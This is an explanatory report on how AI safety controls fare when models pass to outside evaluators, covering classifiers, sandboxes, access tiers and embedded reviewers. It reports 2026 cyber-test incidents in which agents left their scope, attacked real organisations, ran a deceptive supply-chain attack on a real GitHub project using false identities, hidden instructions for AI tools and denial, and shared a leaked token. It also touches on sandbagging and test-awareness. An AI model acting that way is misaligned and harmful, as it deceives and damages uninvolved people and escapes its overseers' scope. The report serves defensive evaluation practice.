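# Keeping AI safety controls in place when models pass to outside partners and evaluators

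## What a handoff is and which safeguards travel with the model

In a group of cybersecurity tests in 2026, the AI company Anthropic told its Claude models that they had no internet access. But Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built the test environment with internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

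AI developers regularly let other organisations use models that the public cannot use, or cannot use in the same form. Testing firms, non-profit groups and government institutes check models for dangerous abilities before release, selected customers try them early, and cloud companies run them on their own servers. A handoff is the point at which a model, or a run of an AI agent, comes under the systems or staff of another organisation. A control is any measure that limits what a model can do or reveals what it did, such as software, a contract clause or a person who reads the logs. Safeguards are the controls that a developer normally ships with a released model. At a handoff, some safeguards go with the model and others stay behind, depending mostly on where each one is located.

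### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and an evaluator is an outside organisation that carries one out. The evaluations that caused trouble in 2026 tested agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an agent as at least one generative model together with "scaffolding software" that gives it tools and leaves it discretion in using them. The harness, which is similar to scaffolding, is the software that gives a model its task and tools and records what it does. The transcript is the full record of a run, including the prompts, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

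Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges are two recurring kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Anthropic's versions supply a fictional scenario and prescribe no method. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent works through many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, routinely uses such ranges, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The two can overlap, since a range may end with a flag.

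A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems. It differs from a range, which is what the model is supposed to attack, and even a very realistic range can sit inside a leaky sandbox. Scope is the set of targets, actions and networks authorised for a model during a run, whether or not the sandbox blocks the rest. At Irregular, neither scope nor the sandbox confined the models, because Anthropic's prompt did not limit where they could look for the flag and the network did not stop them.

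Scope also determines what counts as a failure. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the policies, controls or security measures its operator uses to define the task or ensure human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit, which matters for a case like Anthropic's, where nobody had explicitly told the model to leave real companies alone. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an outsider hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, and the hijacking falls outside the definition's main focus. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment has also caused a control incident, even if no computer break-in was involved.

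Classifiers are the safeguard most often at issue in a handoff. A classifier is a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and blocks prohibited content or actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists developing malware and writing offensive exploits as examples of what the company's classifiers block, but cyber evaluations are meant to measure these same skills.

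### Where each control resides

Safety training changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so its effects go wherever the weights go. The strength of those effects varies between models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model), Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. An evaluator who puts a new model into an existing setup may therefore weaken this safeguard without changing any settings.

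Classifiers and account monitoring for misuse run in the developer's serving system, the servers and software through which users reach the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, which shows how far this layer can be separated from the model. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the public with safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, and offers Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations with some of those restrictions relaxed. The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, is also part of this layer. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A partner that uses its own system prompt for a test must write its own safety instructions or test without them.

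Network limits, sandboxes and credential restrictions are part of the environment where the agent acts. Whoever operates the machines controls these safeguards, and in an outside evaluation that is often the partner.

The remaining controls are staff who approve or stop a run, and contract terms that set the targets, the excluded systems and the duty to report an accident. A contract can require a partner to keep a network closed, but the partner still has to do it. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that the usual terms of a security test are based on the assumption that the environment behaves as both parties think it does. The contracts may also be too weak. Participants in a May workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, saw a need for stronger provisions on incident notification and vendor responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's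 *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

The table compares these four locations across four common arrangements. An API (application programming interface) is the connection through which a partner's software sends requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

| Where the control resides | Partner calls the model by API | Developer runs a partner's test environment | Partner hosts the model | Developer releases the weights |
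|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: safety training | Present, unless the developer supplies a version without it | Present, unless the developer chooses a version without it | Travels with the copy; the partner may be able to alter it if it can retrain the model | Present at release; anyone can retrain the model and may weaken it |
| Developer's serving system: classifiers, account monitoring | Available; on unless the developer turns it off or lets the partner do so | Available; developers often turn classifiers off for cyber tests | Stays behind unless the partner installs and runs an equivalent | Absent; each user may add filters or not |
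| Environment: sandbox, network limits | Partner builds and checks it | Partner builds it; the two sides must settle who checks it | Partner secures the agent's sandbox and the servers that hold the model | Each user's own, if there is one |
| People and contracts | Access agreement; the developer can withdraw access | Agreement plus staff on both sides of each run | Agreement must also cover access to the servers, logs and incident reports | Licence terms; no way to recall copies |

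The entries for a hosting partner are inferences from who operates the servers, and a contract can change them, for instance by requiring the host to run the developer's classifiers. The API column has firmer support. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that an API can provide even fairly deep access without the model's parameters leaving the developer's servers. Safeguards in the serving system can therefore stay in place, although the developer does not always control whether they are on. AISI writes that, as a trusted testing partner, it can disable the developers' filters itself.

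Models reached the open internet under both of the first two arrangements. Anthropic used its own prompt in Irregular's environment, whereas OpenAI (2026) describes Irregular as running the tests on OpenAI's models. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta was also affected. In each case the network limits were part of the environment, so a fault in one partner's setup could affect several developers at once, however carefully each had trained its model.

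When a model's weights are released, safety training is the only technical control that reliably reaches the user, and even that may not last. In October 2026 AISI published an assessment of data filtering, which removes hazardous material before training, in openly released protein models. AISI found that filtering was effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", which is further training by whoever holds the weights. The finding concerns specialised biological models and applies to a chat model's refusals only by analogy, but both controls are weak because the user can keep changing the model that contains them.

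### Why evaluators ask for lowered safeguards

An evaluator who tests a model with every safeguard running measures the model and its safeguards together. A low score may then mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it has the skill but a safeguard blocked the answer. Charnock and colleagues use the term "false negative" for a test that misses a dangerous capability the model has. This mistake is serious because the safeguards may not hold. If someone later finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the filters, the public is exposed to the capability that the test missed.

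Anthropic's own measurements show how much safeguards can distort an evaluation. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect cyber work, the system falls back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports in the system card for that release that Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber evaluations, while Mythos 5, which runs without those classifiers, scores far higher on skills such as exploit development. An outsider who tested only Fable 5's cyber skills would in effect be testing Opus 4.8. Safeguards also hid a smaller improvement between Opus 4.8 and its predecessor. Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.8 system card that the newer model was somewhat more capable on most cyber evaluations when both ran without safeguards, but that the two were comparable when safeguards were on.

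This is the reason for reduced-safeguard access, in which the developer or the partner switches off some of a model's normal safeguards, usually to measure what the model can do. OpenAI says the purpose is to measure underlying capability, and it cautions that these configurations do not show how its models ordinarily behave in public use. That caution is fair, because a reduced-safeguard test shows only how much the safeguards have to hold back. Finding out whether they do so requires a separate test with the safeguards on.

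Lowering safeguards carries its own risk, which turned out to be different from the ones researchers had considered. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues discussed leaks of proprietary information and, in extreme cases, a malicious evaluator using the model for an attack. They thought that technical, legal and physical safeguards could probably contain both risks. In the incidents of the following summer, the models themselves took the harmful actions while pursuing tasks that evaluators had set in good faith.

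### Classifier-off and helpful-only models

"Lowered safeguards" can refer to either a classifier-off model or a helpful-only model, which Charnock and colleagues list as distinct forms of access. A classifier-off model has the same safety-trained weights as the ordinary model, but the external filter is switched off in the serving system. A helpful-only model has different weights because it has not learned to refuse harmful requests; the developer either leaves out that part of training or works from a version that never had it. It normally runs without classifiers too, since a filter would defeat its purpose.

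A classifier-off model can therefore still refuse requests during an evaluation. Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards but refused malicious coding and computer-use requests at rates comparable to those of recent Claude models. Anthropic used a separate helpful-only variant to test how well the model could run an influence campaign, and it says that outside evaluators may receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. An evaluator who wants to measure the upper limit of a capability has reason to ask for the helpful-only version. But evaluators may learn more from the classifier-off model about what a criminal could do after defeating the public product's filters, since the criminal would still face the model's refusals.

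The distinction matters for safety, but less than one might hope. The Claude models in the incidents at Irregular had their classifiers off but still had their safety training. One of the three stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real, but another reached the same conclusion and continued. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but they are enough to show that safety training is no substitute for a sealed environment.

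Loose vocabulary alone can cause errors. Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes Mythos 5.1 in its summary as having "more permissive safeguards" and some pages later as having "no safeguards". It also describes the helpful-only version as lacking "any safeguards". A partner who reads only that a model comes without safeguards cannot tell whether it will refuse anything. The term "classifier-off" also needs to specify which filters are off, because filters cover separate domains. Anthropic relaxes its biology safeguards through one verification programme and plans to relax its cyber safeguards through another. An access agreement therefore has to name the version of the weights and list the filters for each domain.

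### Three ways to lose a control

A control can fail at a handoff because someone deliberately removes it without replacing it, because each side assumes the other is responsible for it, or because it stays the same while the model becomes too capable for it.

Deliberate removal is the easiest to see in the record. Anthropic ran its cyber tests without classifiers for the reasons above, and it acknowledges that this is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. It also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. It gives no test results for this, but the claim fits what those classifiers are built to do. Anthropic later said it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. The tests lacked a compensating control, which is a control that replaces one somebody has deliberately removed.

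Switching the ordinary classifier back on would have blocked the test. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that existing monitors and most classifiers flag most of a model's legitimate offensive actions in a cyber evaluation as problematic. The replacement has to distinguish attacks on the simulated target from attacks on anything else, so it needs information about the test's scope. In August, Anthropic deployed a narrower classifier in its internal evaluations that detects and blocks unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the test environment.

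The evidence that either company mistakenly relied on the other is more ambiguous. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and in the same post to a "misconfiguration" that neither company knew about. A misunderstanding suggests that the companies held different beliefs about what they had agreed, whereas a misconfiguration can happen even when they agree. Neither company has published what it believed about who would check the network. Irregular plans a clearer process for documenting and agreeing with customers on the setup, assumptions and parameters of each test, "to prevent future misunderstandings", which suggests that a misunderstanding was at least part of the cause. Anthropic concedes that carefully checking every internet path before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies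 could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

A control can also fail when no one has removed or forgotten it. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed sandbox through a software flaw that nobody had known about. That same month, AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a test. The institute had allowed open internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also had not told the agents to keep away from real people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

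This kind of loss is the hardest to catch by inspection, because every control is still present and would pass a checklist that covers only whether each one exists. NIST, NSA and CISA now advise organisations to design their security on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of the kind it experienced, but doubts that this will remain true as models grow stronger. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published by AISI, reports that the institute was able to resume most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding monitoring of runs in progress and reassessing the design of the tests.

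## Choosing where the evaluation runs and how much access to give

AISI could tighten internet access and add monitoring because it ran the test environment itself. An evaluator working on someone else's machines would have had to ask their owner to make those changes. Where a test runs therefore largely determines who can prevent, detect and stop a failure. The evaluator can call the model from its own systems, the developer can run the evaluator's tasks, or the evaluator can work inside the developer's organization. The two sides must also agree on how much of the model the evaluator may examine, and for how long.

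### The environment, the logs and the power to stop

An evaluator that calls the model through an API builds the sandbox, runs the harness and keeps the full transcripts. The developer normally sees the requests that reach its servers and the model's replies. These include most of what the agent reads and writes, because the harness has to send each tool result back to the model, but not the network logs, which show where each command went. An agent that believes it is attacking a simulation can therefore look normal to the developer while its commands reach a real company.

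The evaluator can stop such a run by shutting down its machines, and the developer can stop it by cutting off access, because the agent needs a new reply from the model for every step. But cutting off access does not stop a program that the agent has already installed elsewhere.

If the developer runs the evaluator's tasks, it gets the transcripts first and can halt the agent directly. The evaluator may still supply the environment, as Irregular did for Anthropic, in which case one company can end up with the transcripts and the other with the network logs. The evaluator also has to trust that the developer used the agreed version of the model and reported every run. Charnock and colleagues give this as one reason outsiders should have their own stable access, since a developer could otherwise disclose only favorable runs.

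An embedded evaluator works on the developer's premises and in its systems. The developer controls the environment and the logs and can shut the system down, while the evaluator has permission to look. Anthropic agreed to this kind of arrangement in October 2026 with METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes rights to see and to publish, but mentions no power to halt a run or delay a release.

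Some arrangements fall between these. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. An outside reviewer can also work mainly from documents. For example, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Sandboxing is not an issue in this kind of review, but confidentiality is a major one.

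### Model access, information and time

Developers and evaluators have lacked a common vocabulary for the different kinds of access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about the model, and time.

Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, and sometimes also sees the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its activations (the values it computes while processing text) and its gradients (which show how changing those values or the weights would change the result).

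A developer can give the evaluator information, in more or less detail, about the training data, the configuration in which the model will run, the developer's own test results and the safety measures. For the test results, it might offer as little as a yes-or-no answer on whether they contradict the evaluator's, or as much as the full reports and transcripts.

The taxonomy combines these choices into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the access granted at the level below.

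| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries, chain of thought, versions from different stages of training, helpful-only versions, classifiers on or off | Adds fine-tuning, control over sampling, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, and direct testing of classifiers |
| Information | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, design and performance of safeguards | Adds tool and sampling settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | Adds the make-up of the datasets, full internal reports, filter thresholds and rules on staff access |
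| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| What it adds to a test | Basic assurance; finds obvious weaknesses | More precise estimates; attacks aimed at particular safeguards | Hidden abilities and behaviour that prompting alone misses |
| What it exposes | Unfiltered outputs and some safeguard details | Clues to the model's size and design; methods of bypassing safeguards | Training methods and, in the worst case, parts of the weights |

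A deeper level of access improves a test when, for example, it includes log-probabilities, the model's scores for how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers will miss it about nine times in ten. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can add up the scores along that answer and calculate its probability directly. But the same scores can help someone work out the model's size and architecture, which developers treat as trade secrets.

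Fine-tuning addresses a different weakness of prompting, which is that a model may not show an ability because it refuses or because it deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging). Further training can bring the ability out, which gives the evaluator a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. But the evaluator then holds a dataset and a recipe for defeating the model's safety training, and both would help an attacker if they leaked. White-box tools may detect sandbagging from the model's activations. As of January 2026, however, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model, so the evidence for its value comes from open models.

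One kind of access can partly make up for another. Log-probabilities reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs, which helps when time is short, but extensive documentation is of little use to an evaluator who has only four days to read it. Such substitution has limits. Even an evaluator with the whole training dataset will find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a specific trigger) by prompting the model.

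The levels measure how deeply an evaluator can look into a model, which is a poor guide to how much damage a test might do. AL1 already includes helpful-only models and the ability to switch off classifiers, and the incidents at Irregular needed no deeper access. Granting only the lowest level therefore protects a developer's trade secrets but does almost nothing for containment. The taxonomy also has no category for the test environment, so an agreement that promises "AL2 access" still has to state who closes the network.

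### What counts as "appropriate" access in the EU

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls on signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. It lists three standards that a company's methods might meet: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, which makes AL1 the minimum for a signatory.

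Part of this reading comes directly from the Code, such as the 20 business days for most evaluations. Other parts are inferred. The Code requires companies to provide the model versions with the fewest safety measures, along with their chains of thought, for outside monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues argue that this requirement should also apply before release, because the risks and costs of sharing such versions are about the same then. The argument is reasonable, but a company could dispute it, and Charnock and colleagues accept that the Code is open to interpretation. They also warn that meeting "best practice" or "the state of the art" may not be enough to comply.

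Developers have fallen short of even the minimum. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of the time the Code envisages. Yet Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, because existing technical and legal safeguards can contain most of its risks. If so, evaluators may find it harder to get time than technical access, since a longer test can delay a release and takes up the developer's staff time.

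### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks, as the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a question requires them.

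This arrangement does not fit neatly into AL1, AL2 or AL3. Employee-level access can include incident records and working practices that the taxonomy barely covers, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. But the arrangement excludes model architecture, which would be unusual at AL3, where an evaluator can inspect the model's internals.

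Binding confidentiality agreements cover the team's six members, and according to Clubic, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means that the six cannot freely ask colleagues outside the team for help.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the highest tier also get employee-like access, with similar publication rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic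 is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face. It says its partnerships other than METR's are at an early stage, so as of October 2026 METR's team was the only one embedded at Anthropic.

OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but its work so far looks more limited. METR lists a project, published on 22 October, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. That was a serious test of one control, but much narrower than a standing team with access to the company's records. METR's list, which runs to 5 November, includes no report by an embedded team at OpenAI.

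### Who decides what the public reads

Publication rights were the hardest part to negotiate. Shortly before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

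Under the terms announced the next day, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, which include customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can object publicly without revealing the withheld text. But Anthropic keeps a veto in the lowest tier, so readers of a SecureBio review cannot know whether Anthropic would have let SecureBio publish a harsher one.

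METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much the terms matter. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR could also share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR notes that some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing their content.

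Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He also said that the project began well before the embedded-evaluator commitment and is separate from it. The report therefore doesn't show that the October terms are failing. Those terms will first be tested when METR wants to publish something that Anthropic considers commercially sensitive but that falls outside the agreed categories.

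Access to unpublished material can show evaluators what a report's public wording leaves out. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had made its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version, read by METR, that put the central estimate just below two. In it, Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, but considered its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but only someone with the private numbers could have seen how close the estimate was to two.

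The new right of objection could fill a gap in the older reviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed Anthropic's February risk report, found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and a staff survey. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### Inside or outside

One reason to embed evaluators with the developer is safety. When evaluators work on the developer's hardware, no copy of the model leaves, the developer's access controls still apply, and there is one less set of credentials to steal. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, though the key was for public models and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

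Still, running an evaluation on a developer's own systems does not guarantee containment. METR staff found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal agent monitoring in early 2026, and the October project found more at OpenAI. These findings also support giving outside evaluators internal access, since they would not have seen these weaknesses through an API.

Critics of embedding worry that the teams are too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the flow of internal documents. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Krell thinks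 the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners who rely on decades of established procedure. Others in the security industry were more positive, and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the news the best he had seen all week.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration study, which examined a single question, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people more than eleven weeks and involved about fifteen staff interviews. At that rate, a team of six could handle perhaps two such questions at a time, which supports Krell's view that the arrangement is a pilot.

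Independence is harder to measure. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the acceleration study, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free. But the developer still chooses its examiners, a concern that experts raised with Reuters. A bank cannot choose who examines it. An embedded team also relies on the developer's laptops, records and continued goodwill.

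An outside institute with its own environment can design a test that the developer has not seen and reach its own view of the results. For example, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. A single reviewer inside the company might have settled on one explanation too early.

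Neither arrangement can replace the other, because an embedded team is well placed to check whether a developer's claims match its records, while an outside laboratory is better placed to measure a model without the developer's assumptions. For a cyber test with classifiers turned off, public safety depends less on the evaluator's independence than on whether somebody has sealed the network and can stop the run. The developer and the evaluator could share those tasks wherever the machines are.

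### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

Outside testing also depends on whether the developer, and sometimes its government, is willing to share the model. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI for testing. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report, says this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. It adds that similar US organisations did get access.

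Anthropic has not explained the decision. It declined to comment to the Financial Times, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. A week earlier, it had said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked it to hold the model back, but nobody has confirmed this. The Cabinet Office was conciliatory in public, saying that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and that no country could tackle these risks alone. It also said that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

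Later that month the suspicion became more plausible. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House asked both companies not to share their models of 22 September with British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. A senior US official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy might also explain what happened with Mythos 5.1. But it is hard to reconcile with the early test of Astra, unless US authorities had already finished reviewing that model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that AISI had also tested the earlier Mythos 5, even though Anthropic restricted that model to selected US organisations.

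The evaluator's nationality may therefore have mattered more than its methods or the security of its environment. METR, an American organisation, published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on the day the model launched. Opus 5.5 was one of the models in the reported White House request.

This was a considerable loss for AISI. In 2025, Anthropic had given the institute's researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and classifier data, and had changed its defences in response to what they found. A test after launch can still uncover problems, but by then customers are already using the model. AISI could examine the public Fable 5.1 instead, but that model's safeguards would interfere with the tests the institute would most want to run.

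## Deciding which safeguards to lower

Evaluators who need to lower some safeguards can keep the others in place. For a cyber test in July 2026, AISI turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents open access to the internet. Some of the agents then attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI made both choices deliberately and later explained its reasons, so the case shows in unusual detail how such a decision can go wrong.

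### From the question to the settings

The decision should begin with what the test must measure. The evaluator then lists the safeguards that would distort that measurement, lowers only those, and names a compensating control for each.

To decide which safeguards to lower, the evaluator needs a more specific question than "How good is this model at hacking?" If the question is whether the model can break into a network with a given set of tools, the cyber classifiers must be turned off, but internet access can stay blocked. If the question is whether the model can also gather its own tools and information, it needs some connection to the outside, real or simulated. If the question is whether the model stays in scope when it has a chance to leave, the test needs an exit that looks real to the model but doesn't have to lead anywhere.

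A safeguard distorts a test only if it changes the result. A cyber classifier changes the result of a hacking test, but a biology filter does not and can stay on. Logging and account monitoring can also stay on, as long as they only record activity.

A safeguard can also be lowered only partway. An agent that has to download software needs access to a few download sites, but not the ability to open accounts, upload files or write to strangers.

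Choosing the compensating control is harder. It must protect real targets while leaving the simulated one exposed, and it must still work after the other decisions about safeguards are made. For example, a closed network is a good replacement for a classifier until someone opens the network for a different reason.

The evaluator also should not count the model's own restraint as a replacement for a lowered safeguard. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, covers tests with reduced or disabled safeguards and cautions against relying solely on prompts or built-in model safeguards. It recommends that testers work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. Doing so would also show the evaluator which compensating controls are missing.

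The table applies these steps to AISI's test. The last column is a judgement about what would have been suitable, not a description of what AISI had in place.

| Control | Would it distort a test of hacking skill? | What AISI did | Suitable compensating control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' cyber classifiers | Yes; they block what the test measures | Turned them off | A monitor that knows the scope and blocks actions outside it |
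| Limits on internet access | Partly, if the agent must fetch its own tools | Opened the internet | Access only to the sites that the task requires |
| Separation from AISI's other systems | No | Kept it | None needed |
| Safety training | Possibly, if the model refuses to attack the range | Kept it | None needed, but it cannot replace another control |

AISI had a reason for each of its two choices, but the danger came from combining them. With the classifiers off, network restrictions were the last technical barrier between an agent and the public. Once the network was open too, the only protections left were the model's training and the caution of the people it approached. An approver who considers one safeguard at a time can miss this combined risk.

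### The AISI test of 25 to 28 July

AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two ranges, with 122 runs in all. OpenAI describes the task as a capture-the-flag exercise in which the agent had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. AISI authorised the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but the prompt did not explain how they could use the internet.

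AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI also published the total number of runs for both models, so their rates can be calculated.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions | Actions per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
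| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 | 5.7 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 | 15.6 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol by either measure. The share of runs is the better measure because one Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions, but it is still a weak basis for comparing the models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI's technical report does not establish that the two models faced matching conditions. The runs also influenced one another, because some agents used what others had left behind.

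The clean record of the other five models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they averaged about nine runs each. A model that went out of scope as often as Mythos 5 would complete nine independent runs without an incident about one time in eight.

### What the agents did

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise and found a software project on GitHub, a site where developers share code, whose name matched a keyword from the range's fictional theme. The project had no connection to AISI, but the agent mistakenly linked it to the exercise and planned a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others will install. The agent expected an automatic update to carry the code onto a machine inside the range, letting the agent take control of that machine.

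According to The Hacker News, the agent kept this up for 34 hours. It bundled the malicious code with a working bug fix and invented a second user who vouched for the change. It also wrote to the project's maintainers under false names and left hidden instructions for any AI coding tools that might read the page. When a bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote the history of its changes. The maintainer rejected the code.

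In a separate run, another Mythos 5 agent was using a GitHub account to send commands to software it had planted. It deliberately left an access token where anyone could read it and use it to act through the account. Agents in three other runs, including the GPT-5.6 Sol agent, found the token and used it. The Mythos 5 agent left them a note on how to share the account instead of replacing the token. GitHub eventually suspended the account.

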